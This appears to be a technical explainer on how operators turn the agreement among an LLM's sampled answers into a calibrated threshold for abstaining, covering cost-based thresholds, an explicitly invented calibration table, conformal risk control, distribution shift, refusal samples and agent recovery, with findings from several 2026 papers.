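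The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The correlation there was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues found that the models learned to track consistency early in training and that this carried over to other subjects. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions similar to the training data. On unfamiliar questions, a trained confidence score can therefore miss the same errors as sampling, because it can be high when a model repeats a wrong answer.

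## From an agreement score to a decision to abstain

An operator has to choose a threshold score below which the model abstains, however well the score ranks answers. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how often answers with a given score are right.

### The threshold that the costs imply

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, showing it earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero when

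p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 when c is 3 and to 0.9 when c is 9. When c is 0, the system should always answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that tests that give mistakes and abstentions the same score encourage guessing for this reason.

Abstaining can also carry a penalty, for example when a person has to answer instead. If that penalty is b, the threshold falls to (c − b) / (1 + c). With c at 3 and b at 0.5, the threshold is 0.625 instead of 0.75.

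### Turning a vote share into a probability

The formula uses the probability that the answer is right. The raw vote share matches this probability only if the model is calibrated. An operator can estimate the probability by grading the system's answers to a set of questions, grouping them by vote share, and calculating the fraction correct in each group.

Here are invented results for 500 questions with ten samples each. The last three columns show the results if the system answers only when there are at least as many matches as the row lists. Net score is the number of right answers minus three times the number of wrong ones.

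| Matching samples | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 230 | 92% | 50% | 8.0% | 170 |
| 9 | 60 | 51 | 85% | 62% | 9.4% | 194 |
| 8 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 70% | 11.7% | 186 |
| 7 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 76% | 13.9% | 168 |
| 6 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 82% | 16.6% | 138 |
| 5 or fewer | 90 | 27 | 30% | 100% | 26.2% | −24 |

With c at 3, the threshold is 0.75. A system that used the raw vote share as its estimate of p would answer at eight matches, because 0.8 is above 0.75. But only 70% of the answers with exactly eight matches are right, so showing them lowers the net score from 194 to 186. The system should instead use the accuracy column to estimate p and require nine matches.

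The estimates for small groups are rough. The 70% comes from 40 questions and has a standard error of 7 percentage points. An operator can reduce this error by merging neighbouring groups or fitting a curve that never falls as the vote share rises. The resulting estimates apply only to the model, prompt, sampling settings, equivalence judge and kind of question used to produce them.

It also depends on how the answers are graded. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines systems that translate questions into database queries. Running the queries determines both how the samples are grouped and which ones count as correct, so a flaw in this execution check can distort the agreement score and the grades together.

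### When many questions tie at full agreement

In the table, no threshold gives a selective risk below 8%, because the 250 unanimous answers all have the same agreement score. If c were 19, the threshold would be 0.95 and the system should abstain on every question.

This floor comes from the score, not just from the number of errors. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of questions on which any system must abstain. If the model's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, that share is

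(μ − α) / (1 − α)

When 26.2% of the answers are wrong and the target error rate is 5%, a perfect score would require withholding only 22% of the answers, all of them wrong. Abstaining based on the vote share can't reach the target at any coverage.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous answers to medical multiple-choice questions are wrong. All eight samples from Qwen3-8B agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, and 13.4% of those answers were wrong. On the much harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong.

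They used two more signals to separate right from wrong unanimous answers. One measures whether the conclusions of the eight explanations entail each other. The other tests whether the model changes its answer when asked eight more times with retrieved documents that might contradict it. On three sets of questions, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Together, the two signals had an AUROC of 0.685 on MedQA's unanimous answers.

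With a risk target of 15%, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. A target of 10% is a better test, because the whole group's error rate was already below 15%. The system could meet the 10% target only after Wang and colleagues added more graded questions, and it then answered 21.9% of the group with an error rate of 6.5%. The extra signals reduce the error rate below what unanimity alone achieves, but the system has to withhold most of the unanimous answers.

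### Conformal abstention step by step

An error rate measured on 500 questions may differ from the rate on future questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose the threshold in a way that allows for this:

1. Choose a target error rate α and collect n questions with known answers.
2. For each question, generate a greedy answer and ten more samples at temperature 0.9.
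3. Ask the model how similar each sample is to the greedy answer, and count the samples that match.
4. Grade the greedy answer.
5. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would show.
6. Use the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

The guarantee requires the graded questions and the future question to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent random draws from one pool satisfy this condition. The condition fails if, for example, the operator grades easy questions and users ask hard ones.

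To see why the procedure works, suppose the operator could also grade the future question and chose the lowest threshold that kept the error rate on all n + 1 questions at or below α. The future question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance of showing a wrong answer to it would be at most α. Step 6 adds 1 to count the future answer as wrong, so the actual threshold is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can't increase the number of wrong answers shown.

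The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and future questions, not for each answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that the threshold from one calibration set can produce an error rate above the target.

The error rate here also counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system abstains on. With a 10% target, the invented table gives a threshold of eight matches, because (41 + 1) / 501 is 8.4%. The system then answers 350 questions and gets 41 wrong. Its selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is therefore 11.7%, which is higher than an operator would expect if they took the 10% target as a limit on selective risk.

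Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. The table gives average results with their largest calibration sets of 800 and 3,200 questions.

| Questions and target | Score | Abstention | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% |
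| | Token probability | 61.4% | 3.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| | Token probability | 21.9% | 8.4% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% |
| | Token probability | 54.4% | 6.2% |

All the error rates are below their targets. The system answered many more of the puzzles with match counts than with token probabilities, but on TriviaQA match counts made it abstain on every question. This implies that wrong answers with ten matches out of ten made up about a tenth of all questions or more. Token probabilities rarely tie, so they could divide the answers with ten matches. With a 20% target, the system using match counts on TriviaQA abstained on 14.0% of questions and answered 13.4% of all questions wrongly.

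The figures for Temporal Sequences also depend on a language model's grading of the answers. The researchers estimate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured, which is a large margin for a 5% target.

### Guarantees about the answers shown

Several methods from 2026 limit selective risk itself. This is harder because selective risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, if the system withholds more right answers than wrong ones. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, therefore calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold. The simpler of their two bounds is

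measured risk + √(ln(1/γ) / (2m))

where m is the number of graded questions the system would answer and γ is the chance that the bound is too low. To test K thresholds with a total failure chance of δ, they set γ to δ/K. The system uses the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping the bound at or below the target. If there isn't one, it reports that the target is unattainable.

This changes the guarantee from one that holds on average to one that holds with high probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the method either chooses a threshold that meets the target or returns none. It also requires more graded questions. The 250 unanimous answers in the invented table have a measured risk of 8%. For one threshold chosen in advance and a γ of 5%, the simple bound is 15.7% and the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is 11.4%,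 so neither can guarantee a 10% target. If the measured risk stayed at 8%, the Clopper–Pearson bound would need about 650 unanimous answers, or about 1,300 graded questions, to do so.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method with semantic entropy from ten samples. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B had an overall error rate of 16.3%. With a 10% target, the exact bound let the system answer 51.7% of questions with a selective risk of 8.6%, while the simple bound let it answer 38.1% with a risk of 6.4%. With a 5% target, the exact bound yielded no threshold in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and the simple bound yielded none in any of the 100.

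Their experiments don't quite follow their theorem, which requires thresholds fixed in advance and γ set to δ/K. They tried every observed score as a threshold and used the larger δ each time. With a 5% target, average risk was 5.5% in one case, where 86 of the 100 splits had no acceptable threshold, and 5.7% in another, where 99 had none. The few splits that produce a threshold are likely to be those where the calibration set looks unusually good. An operator who barely obtains a guarantee should therefore grade more questions before relying on it.

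The method in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups sampled programs by their outputs on tests that the model writes, and abstains if no group is large enough. Correct programs can respond differently to invalid inputs, such as a request for a negative-numbered Fibonacci number, so the method removes tests that cause many failures or widely varying outputs. On average, the share of its abstentions that were justified (its precision) was 26.5 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative.

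### When the questions change

A guarantee on the error rate stops applying when users ask different kinds of questions from those used to calibrate the threshold. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a 10% error target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The model was wrong at least 40% of the time on every new dataset, so even with a perfect score, the system would have had to withhold at least a third of its answers to meet the target.

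*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives a bound on how much the average guarantee can weaken on new questions. If the share of questions answered wrongly rises by no more than 3 percentage points at any threshold, a 10% guarantee becomes a 13% guarantee. Measuring that rise requires grading answers to some of the new questions.

A system can also adjust as it receives grades. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested this in 16 settings with the questions in a deliberately difficult order. A fixed threshold missed its target in 14 settings, and standard conformal risk control did so in 4. The adaptive method never missed its target, but it answered nothing in 9 settings. Kotte also proves that if questions can change in any way, a lasting guarantee requires grades for withheld answers as well as those shown.

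### Which answer to show

Once the score passes the threshold, the system can show the greedy answer or one from the largest meaning cluster, as long as the score applies to the answer shown. The largest cluster is the natural choice when voting improves accuracy or the service doesn't offer a greedy answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest showing the answer from that cluster that matches the most other samples. When calibrating the threshold, the operator should grade the same kind of answer the system will show, since a threshold calibrated on greedy answers may not suit majority answers.

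The accuracy of the displayed answer matters as much as the score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared selective answering with TruthRL, a method that trains the model to abstain, using Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. At the same coverage of 72.7%, selective answering with an improved score withheld wrong answers about as precisely as TruthRL did. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk because it also answered more questions correctly.

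### Samples that are themselves refusals

Some samples may say "I don't know". It is safer to count these refusals, like unreadable replies, in the total but never as support for an answer. If six of ten samples refuse and the other four say "Melbourne", Melbourne's share is 0.4. In one of their prompts, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues similarly tell the model that generic answers don't count as matches. If refusals form the largest group, the system should abstain.

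Refusals vary in wording, so the system needs a way to recognise them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into answers, abstentions and claims that the question is unanswerable. Such claims need separate treatment because they may be correct. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) recommends one threshold for whether the question is answerable and another for whether the answer is right. A threshold on answerability alone could not guarantee a wrong-answer rate below 31% for any model tested.

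A system can also instruct the model to refuse when evidence is lacking, and abstain if either the model refuses or the score is poor. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested this on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. The score combined agreement among three samples with stability under rewording and overlap with the supplied text. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the score alone let through answers to seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. The instruction to refuse stopped all seven but also made each model decline one of ten answerable questions. Adding the score to the instruction did not improve results further for these two models and improved them slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

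### Agents that could try again

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as searching files or using tools. When its samples disagree, it can stop, or it can replace the proposed action and continue. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, shows that a score which is good enough for stopping may be useless for recovery. Replacing flagged answers helps only if

e × r − (1 − e) × h > k

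where e is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r is the chance that a replacement corrects a wrong answer, h is the chance that it spoils a right one, and k is the cost of the extra computation, measured in right answers.

Suppose the score flags 100 answers, of which 80 are wrong. Withholding all 100 removes 80 errors and loses 20 right answers. Suppose the model instead generates new answers to replace them, which corrects 10% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones. Replacement then fixes 8 answers and breaks 6. The same score is therefore valuable for abstention but gains only two right answers through replacement, which also takes extra compute.

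In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, agreement across reworded prompts had an AUROC of 0.990, but the check changed no task's outcome and required 4.32 times as many model calls. A larger test on 60 mathematics problems provides little evidence about recovery. The checks based on rewording never replaced an answer. In a separate check of the same problems, only four initial answers were wrong, while a statistically significant result would have required six changed outcomes. Sethi reports these limits and recommends counting the initial errors before running such a comparison.

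Long tasks also make a threshold harder to set. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't give calibrated confidence in the whole task. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, all ten are right about 60% of the time when errors are independent, but 95% of the time when errors always occur together. An operator therefore has to calibrate on the outcomes of complete tasks. The agent also has to check agreement before any action it can't undo, because a low score at the end comes too late to prevent harm.
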